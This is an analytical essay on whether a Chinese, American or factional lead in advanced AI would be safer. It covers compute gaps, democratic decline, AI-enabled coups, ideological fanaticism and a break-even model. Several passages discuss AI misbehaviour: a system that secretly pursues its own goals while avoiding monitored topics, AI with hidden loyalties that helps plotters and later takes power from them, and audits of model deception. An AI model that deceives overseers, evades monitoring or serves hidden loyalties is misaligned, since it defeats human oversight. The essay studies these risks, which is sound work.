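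This comparison assumes that the American winner stays open. That assumption could fail if a president or a few company owners controlled the AI, or if copies of one AI system made most decisions. Openness also doesn't guarantee good values, and surveys find some support for eternal punishment in both countries. The argument therefore favours a pluralistic winner, which may not be the United States.

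### Would the party stop a dangerous AI sooner?

Shih's interview also suggests that China might be more careful than the United States about losing control of AI. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier responsible for science and technology, said at Davos that China should invest in AI but couldn't go all out without knowing where the brakes were. Shih expects the party to place people in government agencies and companies who can stop an AI system if necessary, and is "all but certain" that DeepSeek already has such people, because every major Chinese internet company does.

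In 2026, some writers on AI safety argued that a party obsessed with control would probably see a superintelligence as a rival power, so people who think badly of the party's motives have more reason to trust it to stop an AI that escapes control. They contrasted this with the United States, where companies set the pace and politicians may act only after a public outcry.

The argument makes sense, but officials may be watching for the wrong danger. When Patel asked what would make them shut an AI down, Shih gave the example of AI that spread material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than censors could remove it. A system that secretly pursued its own goals would have good reason to avoid politically sensitive subjects, so an official who monitors an AI's output about the party could easily miss it.

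The leadership may also not believe in the danger. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which China accepts being one or two years behind in AI models and tries to win by using them more widely in factories, robots and weapons. Few people who expected superintelligence soon would accept being behind, so the strategy suggests that China's leaders did not expect it in 2025, though they may have changed their minds since.

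Even an official who notices a problem may not report it. Shih says experts have many ways to advise the leadership, and thinks Xi Jinping, China's leader, is probably better prepared for policy discussions than American leaders. But Xi now makes many decisions in small groups where nearly everyone else ranks below him and nobody dares to contradict him. He purges officials who stall. An engineer who found a dangerous fault would have to report it privately to a superior who might not want to hear it, and could expect punishment for making it public. The Soviet nuclear industry had similar problems before Chernobyl.

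To stop a dangerous AI, someone has to notice the danger, someone has to report it honestly, and leaders have to act in time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of noticing is 50% in both China and the United States. In China, the chance of an honest report is 30% and the chance that leaders then act in time is 90%. In the United States, these chances are 70% and 40%. China would stop the system 13.5% of the time and the United States 14%. Fear of reporting bad news can therefore cancel out the advantage of having leaders who are more likely to act in time.

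Competition would make the problem worse. Shih says that winning the technology competition with the United States is very important to Xi personally. If China took the lead, its margin would probably be small, and American companies would be trying hard to catch up. The Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that both countries keep racing even as they voice concern about AI. Dozens of Chinese companies also still compete with one another, though a single state project could avoid that.

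### Chinese rules and conduct in 2026

Chinese AI policy in 2026 mostly supports the claim that the party wants control. Drexel notes that regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values", which in practice means following the party's line on history and politics. No binding national rule deals as explicitly with the risks from the most advanced AI.

China has also made decisions that slow its AI industry. It has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips, even though the United States lifted its ban on selling them, because it wants to develop its own. The government has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being fired and replaced by AI, which makes AI less profitable for employers. These decisions show that the party will give up some AI progress for industrial independence and jobs, but they are weak evidence of whether it would slow down for safety.

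Some people worry that training a model to hide politically sensitive facts also teaches it to deceive, which would make censorship a safety problem. An audit of DeepSeek found that such facts often appeared in the model's internal reasoning but were missing or reworded in its answers. However, there is no clear evidence that this makes Chinese models more deceptive in general. In one comparison, Z.ai's GLM-5 had a deception rate of 14.5%, compared with about 47% and 59% for two OpenAI models. Both OpenAI models were open-weight, so the result may not apply to the strongest American systems.

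The party would probably shut down an AI that openly defied it. The party seems much less likely to find a hidden danger, or to stop when a system is useful, politically obedient and slightly ahead of its American rivals.

### The same tests for the United States

The American record on caution improved during 2026. The US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5, which showed that it can intervene too. OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed training new models. American employees can take their concerns to journalists, courts or Congress, which makes it harder for one superior to suppress a warning.

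There is more reason to worry about how the US government would use AI it controlled. The Liberal Democracy Index, published by the research project V-Dem, scores countries from 0 to 1 on elections, individual rights and limits on the government, using ratings from several experts on each country. The US score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, which ranks it 51st of 179 countries.

V-Dem describes this as by far the largest one-year drop in the United States since 1789. Only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores for all countries followed a larger fall. The largest fall was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year Germany invaded. The 2025 estimate is uncertain, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62, but even 0.62 is well below 0.75.

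Pew Research Center compares V-Dem's index with scores from Freedom House, a Washington-based democracy organisation, and from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company.

| Index | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 90 | 84 | 81 |
| EIU Democracy Index (0 to 10) | 8.05 | 7.85 | 7.65 |

All three indices show a decline over the decade, but its size varies. From 2024 to 2025, the V-Dem score fell by 24%, Freedom House's by about 4% and the EIU's by about 3%. Someone who relied only on V-Dem might therefore overestimate how much American democracy has weakened.

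The largest falls in V-Dem's ratings were mainly in limits on the executive, the rule of law, individual liberties and freedom of expression. For example, experts gave lower ratings to Congress's investigations of illegal conduct by the executive. These protections would matter most if a president wanted to use advanced AI against domestic opponents.

Elections look healthier, though V-Dem rates them only in election years, so its 2025 scores still reflect the 2024 vote. Its director, Staffan Lindberg, called the 2026 midterms "a critical test", and the opposition Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins. That is good evidence that American voters can still remove people from power, and the new Congress will be able to investigate the president. China has no election that could put an opposition in charge of its legislature.

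The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic gives mixed evidence. Anthropic publicly refused to allow unrestricted use of its model and stayed in business, which would be much harder for a Chinese company. But the Pentagon also had contracts with Anthropic's competitors, so one company's refusal could not stop the government from using AI for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Critics also accuse the White House of trying to harm Anthropic after it refused. If refusing harms a company enough, other companies will agree to the government's terms.

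Drexel adds that American companies helped build China's surveillance system and American AI may be weakening democracy at home through deepfakes and political manipulation. In Drexel's view, China has a clear plan for using AI to strengthen its political system, while the United States mostly waits for courts to decide what existing law allows.

A group of democracies might not be a safer leader, because several members could become less democratic at once. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies, with U.S. decline “unprecedented”* reports that nearly a quarter of the world's countries became less democratic in 2025. Democracy Without Borders counts 44 such countries in V-Dem's data, and reports that V-Dem now classifies the United States as an electoral democracy instead of a liberal one. This backsliding is a problem for Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's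 plans for a democratic lead.

The United States remains much freer than China, and an American has good reason to prefer an American lead. People elsewhere can't vote in either country. A Gallup poll found that more people worldwide disapproved than approved of each country's leadership, so many people outside the two countries may not want either to lead.

### How likely is a Chinese lead?

China has not led in AI models. Since 2023, every model at the frontier has been American, according to an index by the research group Epoch AI. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models were an average of seven months behind, with a range of four to 14 months. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, puts the current gap at six to nine months. That is longer than the 93 days Raschka measured for China's best downloadable model.

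Other measures make China look closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. A small difference in scores can still represent months of work, particularly if both models are near the maximum score on many tests.

The United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, according to Freedom Frequency. The gap is even wider in new chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output will equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

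The largest data centres show a similar difference. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, though the true number could be from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

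Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times as much computing power gives a lead of one to two years. On the same scale, a sevenfold advantage would give a lead of roughly 10 to 20 months. Chinese models trail American ones by less than that, probably because their developers learn from American models, including by training on their outputs. This method, called distillation, helps a company catch up but is of little use once it is ahead. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers.

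China could still take the lead in several ways:

- **It could buy more American chips.** Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. This would require China to start accepting them.
- **It could have more electricity.** Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition to data centres. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, describe how China's huge investment in power generation could help it narrow the gap.
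- **It could learn to make better chips.** A comment on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China "a very serious chance" of overtaking the United States after 2030, when it might master the machines that print the most advanced chips.
- **The United States could slow down alone.** A national pause of more than three months would use up the whole gap that Raschka measured, unless Chinese progress slowed too because there were no new American models to learn from.

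Less drastic safety measures would reduce the lead much less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add 1–2% to the cost of training a model. That would reduce an American advantage in computing power from 10 times to about 9.8 times. Anthropic's six-week delay is almost half of Raschka's 93-day gap, but it does not reduce the national lead if OpenAI and Google keep going.

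A Chinese lead before 2029 therefore looks unlikely (a rough estimate is 5–10%). It is more plausible in the 2030s, when China may have both enough electricity and good chips of its own. A ten-year plan should not assume that the United States will stay ahead.

### A lead of months and a lead of years

A narrow Chinese lead would change little about what the Communist Party could do at home, where it can already use AI for surveillance. Abroad, it would still face rivals with nuclear weapons and AI almost as good as its own. The main danger would be an accident, because both countries would be racing and neither would feel able to spend much time on safety.

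A lead of several years would reduce that pressure. A state with a three-year lead could spend 70% of it, about 25 months, on safety. But its aims would then matter far more, since other countries might be unable to resist it.

| | Lead of a few months | Lead of several years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of losing control | Higher, because rivals are close | Lower, if the state uses the time |
| Repression at home | Already possible | Harder for outsiders to oppose |
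| Power over other countries | Limited by rivals with similar AI | Possibly decisive |

If AI progress speeds up enough during takeoff, a state's narrow lead could become decisive without getting any longer in calendar time.

Drexel thinks neither the United States nor China is likely to gain a lasting, dominant lead, because China has followed so closely. Even a lead of years might not be enough to dominate. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but this did not give it lasting control over the Soviet Union.

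If either country gets years ahead in the near future, it will more likely be the United States, which has far more computing power. For a plan that aims at a wide lead this decade, it is therefore more urgent to know whether Congress and the courts can restrain an American president than how the Chinese Communist Party would rule the world.

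## What an ideological faction or small group would do with a lead

Congress and the courts can restrain an American president partly because a president needs many people to carry out orders. Advanced AI could let a much smaller group take control, such as a chief executive with a few loyal staff, a president's inner circle, or officials who share a doctrine. Such a group could take over a lead that a more trustworthy institution had already gained, instead of having to build its own.

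In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that someone could use AI to stage a coup even in an established democracy. They think the people most likely to do so are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A strategist who asks only whether "the United States" or "Anthropic" is trustworthy may therefore be judging the wrong actor.

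The study is about AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons and planning strategy. The danger of someone using such AI to seize power would exist even with several equally advanced companies, though it is much greater with a single leading project. Solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger, because an AI that reliably follows orders is useful to a plotter. If alignment failed without anyone noticing, the AI might help the plotters take power and later take it from them.

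### Three risk factors for a coup

One risk factor is an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders. A leader may want obedient AI for ordinary reasons, such as getting things done faster, long before thinking about a coup. It is also hard to specify what the AI should obey instead. A head of state has real authority over the armed forces, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the president may disagree about what is legal. Forethought warns that a war or other emergency could lead a government to deploy such systems before anyone has settled what they should obey.

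Another is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution while secretly working for someone else. Forethought considers a company's own leaders the most likely source. In 2025 it judged that AI systems' deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that staff would probably notice an attempt to create a hidden loyalty. More capable AI could hide its loyalty better, and fewer people would be watching if AI did most of the research. Detection methods will improve too, so it isn't clear whether concealment or detection will come out ahead. But outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, or too little access to its models.

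The last is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. High costs, faster AI research and government centralisation could all reduce the number of leading projects. Within each project, the company may let fewer people use its strongest models because it considers the models too dangerous to share. A chief executive or head of state could still demand full access.

Precautions against misuse can concentrate power. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models is an example. Learning to detect misuse is a good reason to wait, but while a company holds back a model, its own staff may be the only people who can use it.

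Suppose that 2% of senior people would abuse unrestricted access to such AI. The chance that at least one person with access would abuse it is about 64% if 50 people have it, and about 10% if only five do. Limiting access lowers this risk, but it also leaves fewer people to resist an abuser. An abuser in the larger group would have 49 colleagues with equally capable AI who might notice and resist, while one in the smaller group would have only four, whom the abuser may have chosen.

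The risk factors also make each other more likely. AI that openly obeys a company's leader could help create hidden loyalties in later systems, and exclusive access could make those loyalties harder for outsiders to detect. If the three factors were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring, the chance of all three occurring together would be 0.1%. If the first raised the chance of each of the others to 50%, that chance would be 2.5%.

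No one has carried out a coup with AI this advanced, so the argument rests on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios. Loyal AI workforces and hidden loyalties become most dangerous only when governments and armed forces rely heavily on AI, and outsiders can watch for that reliance. Exclusive access is harder to detect because, as Forethought noted in 2025, companies had no duty to tell the public what their internal models could do. Forethought thinks countermeasures, such as sharing access among several institutions, could make the overall risk very low if work on them begins early.

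### How a trusted institution changes hands

In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson distinguishes military coups from *executive coups*, in which a head of state gradually removes the limits on their power. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, but they are less well protected against executive ones. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century. By 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian, though it is hard to say exactly when it stopped being a democracy.

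A leader who attempts this today needs many supporters and has to offer them an ideology or some other justification. Davidson told AXRP that AI could weaken this constraint by replacing the supporters. The leader could then abandon the ideology or follow it much further than the supporters would have wanted.

A company could change in a similar way. In one scenario, it gains its lead with careful engineers, a strong board and a sincere chief executive. AI then takes over most of the research, and the engineers who might have objected to a bad order leave. A few years later, a chief executive who wants power inherits the company's AI, government contracts and good reputation. The lead makes this more likely because it makes the job more attractive to people who want power.

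How long an institution leads therefore also matters. If a faction has a 2% chance of capturing it each year, the chance over ten years is about 18%. Good evidence about the people in charge at the start does little to reduce the risk in later years.

Outside checks may weaken over the same period. If the company's AI becomes far more capable than anyone else's, the government might need that same AI to find out whether it is trustworthy.

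*AI-enabled coups*, a post that introduces the Forethought study, warns that someone who seized control of the country leading in AI could go on to dominate the world. It rates the risk as about as important as AI takeover and much more neglected.

### What makes a faction fanatical

David Althaus and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, are especially worried about people who would seize power for a cause. They identify three marks of fanaticism:

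- **Absolute certainty.** Fanatics believe that a leader, party or text has the whole truth, and they treat doubt as evil.
- **A world divided into good and evil people.** They are devoted to their own group and regard its enemies as beyond redemption.
- **Willingness to use any means.** They think their cause justifies mass violence.

A group is most dangerous when it holds hateful beliefs, is closed to evidence and is willing to use violence. Someone with hateful beliefs who is still open to evidence might change their mind, and someone who rejects violence will do less harm. Unusual or strong convictions alone do not make a group dangerous. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he was open to evidence, worked with people of other races and opposed violence.

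Althaus and colleagues estimate that 500 million to a billion people, roughly 6–12% of the world's population, could count as fanatics. They stress that this estimate is very uncertain because it depends on where one draws the line and on what people tell pollsters. Among authoritarian governments, they consider only those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan clearly fanatical. These countries together produce about 0.5% of the world's GDP. They think China's leaders long ago replaced Mao's fanaticism with pragmatism, though they still enforce ideological conformity.

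Fanatics tend to be bad at science and at making allies, so a fanatical state is unlikely to build the best AI. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". But a faction that captured a leading company or government would get its AI despite these weaknesses.

### Did fanaticism cause the worst atrocities?

Althaus and colleagues argue that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. These include the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China and mass killing under Hitler, Stalin and Mao. The exceptions are Leopold II's rule of the Congo, which they attribute mainly to greed, and the First World War, which they attribute mainly to competition between states.

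They found 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten worst account for 181 million of the 266 million deaths, or 68%. In a separate analysis of who did the killing, they attribute 69% of deaths to fanatical actors and less than 3% to democracies.

The count depends on several choices. It starts in 1800, which excludes most deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people. It divides the Second World War into three entries. Merging them would leave eight entries, with fanaticism a major driver of six, and two other events would join the list. The count covers only intentional killing, so it leaves out famines that governments failed to prevent.

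Althaus and colleagues acknowledge these choices but think the main finding would hold under different ones. They leave out unintended deaths because intentional killing shows more about what people want, and advanced technology will let powerful people get more of what they want. Counting famines would add several under British rule, but also one that ideology helped to cause, the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward.

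It is harder to say what counts as a major driver. For each of the eight, they judge that fanaticism was among the few most important causes, alongside others such as economic collapse and competition for power. Another historian could accept every death toll and still think some of these wars would have happened without fanaticism.

Another problem with using the count to judge a leader is that it measures how often fanatics were involved when atrocities happened, rather than how often fanatics commit atrocities when they get the chance. Most people who qualify as fanatics under the estimate above never kill anyone. Better evidence comes from cases where fanatics controlled a powerful state, and their record in those cases is terrible.

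Critics also object that people with confident liberal or technocratic views have justified mass violence. In 1965 and 1966, an anti-communist purge in Indonesia killed 500,000 to a million people, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western governments that claimed to defend freedom. In the nineteenth century, British officials used free-market ideas to justify doing little about major famines. Technocrats can cause enormous harm without hating anyone if they treat people only as statistics.

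Defenders of the theory reply that Western support for the purge came from fanatical anti-communism and betrayed liberal principles. Communists often defend communism against Stalin's record in the same way. If every atrocity by a liberal government counts as a betrayal of liberalism, no atrocity can be evidence against liberalism. A fairer test is whether a government's actions show the three marks, whatever it calls itself. American policy on Indonesia showed at least a willingness to accept mass killing for a cause.

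The defenders have a stronger point about correction. Liberal democracies have elections, courts and a free press, which can expose crimes and remove the people responsible. The United States eventually declassified documents about its part in the Indonesian killings, though far too late for the victims. A faction with a decisive strategic advantage might never have to admit what it had done.

### Why fixed aims resist reflection and compromise

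Many hopeful plans for a world with superintelligence depend on people changing their minds. One is a *long reflection*, in which humanity would examine its values carefully before doing anything irreversible. Fanatics would see little reason to take part, because they think they already have the answer.

Another hope is *moral trade*, in which groups with different values make deals that benefit both. If one group cares most about happiness and another about wisdom, they could build a society with plenty of each. No such deal was possible between Nazis and Jews, because Nazi ideology required the elimination of Jews. Fanatics may also regard any compromise as betrayal.

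Even when a deal is possible, others may not trust fanatics to keep it. Althaus and colleagues argue that fanatics' threats are more believable than their promises, because everyone knows fanatics think their opponents deserve to suffer. Nazi Germany, for example, signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union and invaded it two years later. This distrust makes war more likely, since a rival may prefer to fight early rather than rely on a promise.

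Some researchers hope that AI could help by doing what its user would want after learning and reflecting more. This might work for a ruler who wants to be wiser, but a religious fanatic might want to be more devout, and the AI would then reinforce the fanaticism. The argument that secure power improves rulers has the same weakness, because it depends on the ruler being willing to reconsider.

Eliezer Yudkowsky once suggested that terrorists clever enough to build an aligned superintelligence might also be humble enough to consider everyone's values. Althaus and colleagues reply that terrorists could instead steal or adapt someone else's work. A faction inside the leading company would not need to steal it.

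Aims that seem fixed sometimes change. Many fanatics eventually reform, and China moved away from Mao's policies. But China changed course only after Mao died, when his successors could choose differently. If AI kept a leader in power and medical advances greatly extended the leader's life, successors might never get that chance.

### A survey on eternal punishment

Althaus and colleagues also surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia to estimate how many people hold values that would be disastrous if advanced AI were used to pursue them. One question was whether, if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish all evil people forever.

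They then removed people who failed either of two attention checks, admitted to answering dishonestly or gave an implausible age. They also removed people whose answers clearly contradicted each other, such as those who said that 80% of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and 60% deserved unbearable pain forever. This left 1,084 people, or 35% of the original sample.

To count as consistent, a respondent had to agree with a statement in favour of eternal punishment, choose "forever" from 11 durations, and say that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. About 16–19% of respondents in China and 10–14% in the United States met all three conditions, depending on the statement. For the question about creating hell, 11–25% met them, depending on which of the six countries they were in.

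The data have serious problems. Only 13% of the Pakistani respondents passed the filters. Even among those who did, 51% wanted to create hell but only 10.5% met all the conditions, so many people either answered carelessly or did not mean what their answers suggested.

A critic noticed an even stranger result in the supplementary tables, where a quarter of Chinese respondents apparently thought that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever. The researchers explained that this table included people who had failed the checks. Excluding them lowered the figure to 10%. The critic replied that the size of the drop suggested the Chinese respondents had been less careful overall, so even the filtered Chinese data might be less reliable than the American data.

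The researchers answered that someone clicking at random would be very unlikely to meet all the conditions, and that the main results held up even when they dropped every attention check. A rough calculation supports the first point. Three of the seven answers to each statement count as agreement, and one of the 11 durations is "forever", so a random clicker would qualify only about 4% of the time, which is too rarely to explain a result of 10% or more.

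Careless answers aren't always random, though. Althaus and colleagues suggest that some people read quickly, saw the words "evil people" and simply expressed strong disapproval.

The comparison between countries is weaker still. The researchers recruited the Chinese respondents through one online platform and many of the Americans through another. The platform matters, since 39% of Americans from one were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% from the other. The survey suggests that a worrying minority in both countries will endorse eternal punishment in a questionnaire, but it is poor evidence that a Chinese leader would be more likely to carry it out than an American one.

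People who hold a cruel opinion usually need others' help to act on it, and they have many chances to reconsider first. Althaus and colleagues point out that sufficiently powerful AI could make acting on a preference as quick as answering a survey.

### Could a safety-minded faction fit the pattern?

The beliefs of people who worry about AI risk could also justify extreme measures, though such people may seem unlikely fanatics. Suppose a group thinks that the future could contain 10 quadrillion lives, and that seizing control of AI would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. By its calculation, the seizure would save an expected 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, so almost any crime would seem worth committing to achieve it.

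Althaus and colleagues accept that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about AI, could become fanatical too. They prefer to promote principles such as the rule of law and the separation of powers, partly because these are more concrete.

A safety-minded faction might give an AI control of the world rather than rule it itself. *The third option in alignment* imagines a group, mostly from scientific backgrounds, that decides to do this because the AI could end war and inequality. The essay argues that this could never happen democratically. Everyone else would have to live under a government they had not chosen, even if the group gained nothing from it.

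A group's good aims only partly protect against it seizing power. Davidson argues in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their respect for law, freedom and cooperation, and only partly on their long-term goals. Someone who judges actions purely by their results has a reason to seek power whatever results they want. A well-meaning group with no rules against seizing power could therefore be more likely to try than a selfish group that respects the law.

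The three marks give a mixed picture of AI safety as a movement. Many people in the field express their beliefs as probabilities and revise them, as Greenblatt did with the risk of AI takeover, rather than holding them with absolute certainty. But a group that is unsure how dangerous AI is can still be certain that its own members should be in charge.

A milder version of the problem is easier to imagine inside a company. Some critics think that well-meaning employees will support every safety measure that requires little sacrifice, but will find a responsible-sounding reason to go ahead whenever caution would mean giving up power. Without being fanatics, these employees could help a small group gain control while believing that they were preventing a disaster.

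It helps to ask such a group what would make it give up power, who outside the group could decide that it must, and what it would refuse to do even to prevent extinction. A group that answers "nothing" or "nobody" resembles the fanatics in an important way, however good its reasons for worrying about AI. Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have is a good sign, since a faction with a secret plan would want fewer people to have that access.

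### Power for its own sake or for a cause

| | Wants power for itself | Wants power for a cause |
|---|---|---|
| What would satisfy it | Wealth, status and safety | Perhaps only a world that follows its doctrine |
| What others can offer | Money, guarantees or a share of power | Only what the doctrine allows |
| What deters it | A serious risk of losing everything | Less, if members are willing to die |
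| What it reveals beforehand | Little, because honesty would cost it support | Often a lot, because it wants converts |
| What happens when the leader dies | The project may end | Followers may continue it |

A selfish ruler who controlled superintelligence might be satisfied with abundance, but a fanatical one is more likely to care how other people live, what they believe and whether they deserve punishment. Conflict over these things would continue however rich everyone became.

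Fanatics can be easier to recognise than people who want power only for themselves, who have more reason to sound reasonable. Hitler set out racial theories and advocated violence in *Mein Kampf* years before taking power, and Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906. Alarming statements like these deserve to be taken seriously, even from a group that seems too small to matter.

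Whether a selfish or a fanatical group is the greater danger depends on how likely each is to seize power and how much harm it would do. Suppose a selfish group has a 5% chance of seizing power and would do 1 unit of harm, while a fanatical group has a 1% chance and would do 20 units. The expected harm is 0.05 from the selfish group and 0.2 from the fanatical one, so the fanatical group is the greater danger even though it is much less likely to succeed. If it would do only 3 units of harm, its expected harm would fall to 0.03, and the selfish group would be the greater danger.

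Some readers of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* thought it underestimated the danger from conquerors who weren't fanatics. The Mongols killed vast numbers of people to build an empire, yet tolerated many religions. European colonisers also had material reasons for conquest. On this view, such atrocities happen because one side becomes much stronger than the other, and a benevolent leading actor offers little protection because its values can change.

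The essay's defenders replied that the United States was far stronger than any rival from about 1990 to 2015, and that this was one of the most peaceful periods in relations between states. They also argued that a pure conqueror would have no reason to torture people forever and might accept a deal. The American example shows that great power doesn't always lead to mass killing, but it is weak evidence about a faction without constraints, because the United States still faced elections, courts and other countries' nuclear weapons.

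Real factions usually combine the two motives. Althaus and colleagues note that leaders such as Stalin, Mao and Hitler were often narcissistic and ruthless, while many of their followers were ordinary people looking for meaning. These leaders needed followers who believed in the cause, and those followers could expect them to serve it. If AI can do the followers' work, the leader's private motives will matter much more than what the movement promised.

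## How to work out whether a wider lead helps

A wider lead gives a trustworthy leader more time to make AI safe. It also gives an untrustworthy leader a better chance of taking power. A strategist can compare the two effects with four numbers:

- *q* is the chance that the leader is trustworthy.
- *a* is how much the wider lead lowers the risk of catastrophe if the leader is trustworthy, in percentage points.
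- *b* is how much it raises the risk of a power grab if the leader is not.
- *h* is how bad a power grab would be compared with a catastrophe, such as losing control of AI. If *h* is 0.5, it would be half as bad.

### The break-even point

The expected benefit of the wider lead is *q* × *a*, and the expected harm is (1 − *q*) × *b* × *h*. They are equal when *q* × (*a* + *bh*) = *bh*, so the break-even probability is

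q* = bh / (a + bh)

The wider lead helps if the leader is more likely than this to be trustworthy.

Suppose a wider lead lowers the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points if the leader is trustworthy and raises the risk of a power grab by 9 points if the leader is not. If a power grab is half as bad as a catastrophe, the wider lead helps when the probability that the leader is trustworthy is above 4.5 / 10.5, or about 0.43. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 9 / 15, or 0.60. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured either effect.

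A leader that is 70% likely to be trustworthy passes both tests. But *q* has to be the chance that the leader will still be trustworthy when it has decisive power. If a faction has an 18% chance of capturing the institution before then, as in the earlier ten-year example, *q* falls from 70% to about 57%, which is too low if *h* is 1.

The formula also assumes that an untrustworthy leader would do no useful safety work, but a power-seeking leader would have reason to do some, because it needs AI that obeys. If the wider lead also lowered the risk of catastrophe by 3 percentage points under such a leader, the break-even probability would fall from 0.43 to 0.20 with *h* at 0.5, and from 0.60 to 0.50 with *h* at 1.

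### Three kinds of leader

Giving each kind of leader its own value is more accurate than dividing leaders into trustworthy and untrustworthy, which treats a reckless company like a would-be dictator. In this example, a power grab is half as bad as a catastrophe, and the values are in percentage points of catastrophe risk avoided.

| Kind of leader | Value of a wider lead | Hopeful mix | Worrying mix |
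|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | +6 | 50% | 20% |
| Reckless | +1 | 30% | 40% |
| Power-seeking | −4.5 | 20% | 40% |
| **Expected value** | | **+2.4** | **−0.2** |

In the worrying mix, the leader is more likely than not to have no interest in seizing power, but the wider lead is still slightly harmful on balance. It helps too little under a reckless leader to offset the harm it does under a power-seeking one.

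Even +1 may be too high for a reckless leader, because a company that is reckless by temperament would spend most of a longer lead building stronger systems. With a value of −1, the totals fall to +1.8 and −1.0.

### Comparing the leader with the runner-up

A wider lead also makes the runner-up less likely to overtake the leader, which is an extra benefit if the runner-up would be worse.

Suppose the total danger is equivalent to a 20% risk of catastrophe if the leader wins and a 30% risk if the runner-up wins. If the wider lead raises the leader's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, it avoids one more percentage point of risk. In the worrying mix, the value of the wider lead then rises from −0.2 to +0.8. But if the runner-up is safer, with a 15% risk, the value falls to −0.7.

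Widening the lead helps less as the lead grows. A leader that already has a 98% chance of winning can gain at most two more percentage points, which are worth only 0.2 in the first example. A dangerous runner-up is therefore only a weak reason to widen a lead that is already large, though it is still a good reason to stay ahead.

Whether a wider lead helps also depends on who is in second place. China is the country behind the United States, but the company behind Anthropic is usually OpenAI or Google. The AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, so fear of China is not much of a reason to help either company beat the other.

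### "If we slow down, someone worse wins"

This argument depends on three claims: that the rival would win if the leader slowed down, that the rival would be worse, and that the winner could control what it built. If nobody can control superintelligence, it matters much less who builds it.

People can accept great danger because of this argument. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Suppose a country can raise its chance of winning by 20 percentage points if it accepts 10 more points of catastrophe risk. The trade is worthwhile only if, compared with the country's own victory, a rival's victory would be more than half as bad as a catastrophe.

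Aschenbrenner's more careful version is that a "healthy lead" lets the United States "cash in" some of its time for extra alignment work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would use a lead this way, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. They also warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States. If they are right, *a* is smaller and *b* is larger than Aschenbrenner expects. The case for doubting American caution is somewhat weaker now that the government has suspended Fable 5 and told developers to hire outside auditors.

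Rendall and colleagues say it is far from clear that China is racing, because it has not adopted the secrecy and technology controls typical of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI throughout the economy. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says only that China will explore ways to develop general AI. The article adds that the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would need.

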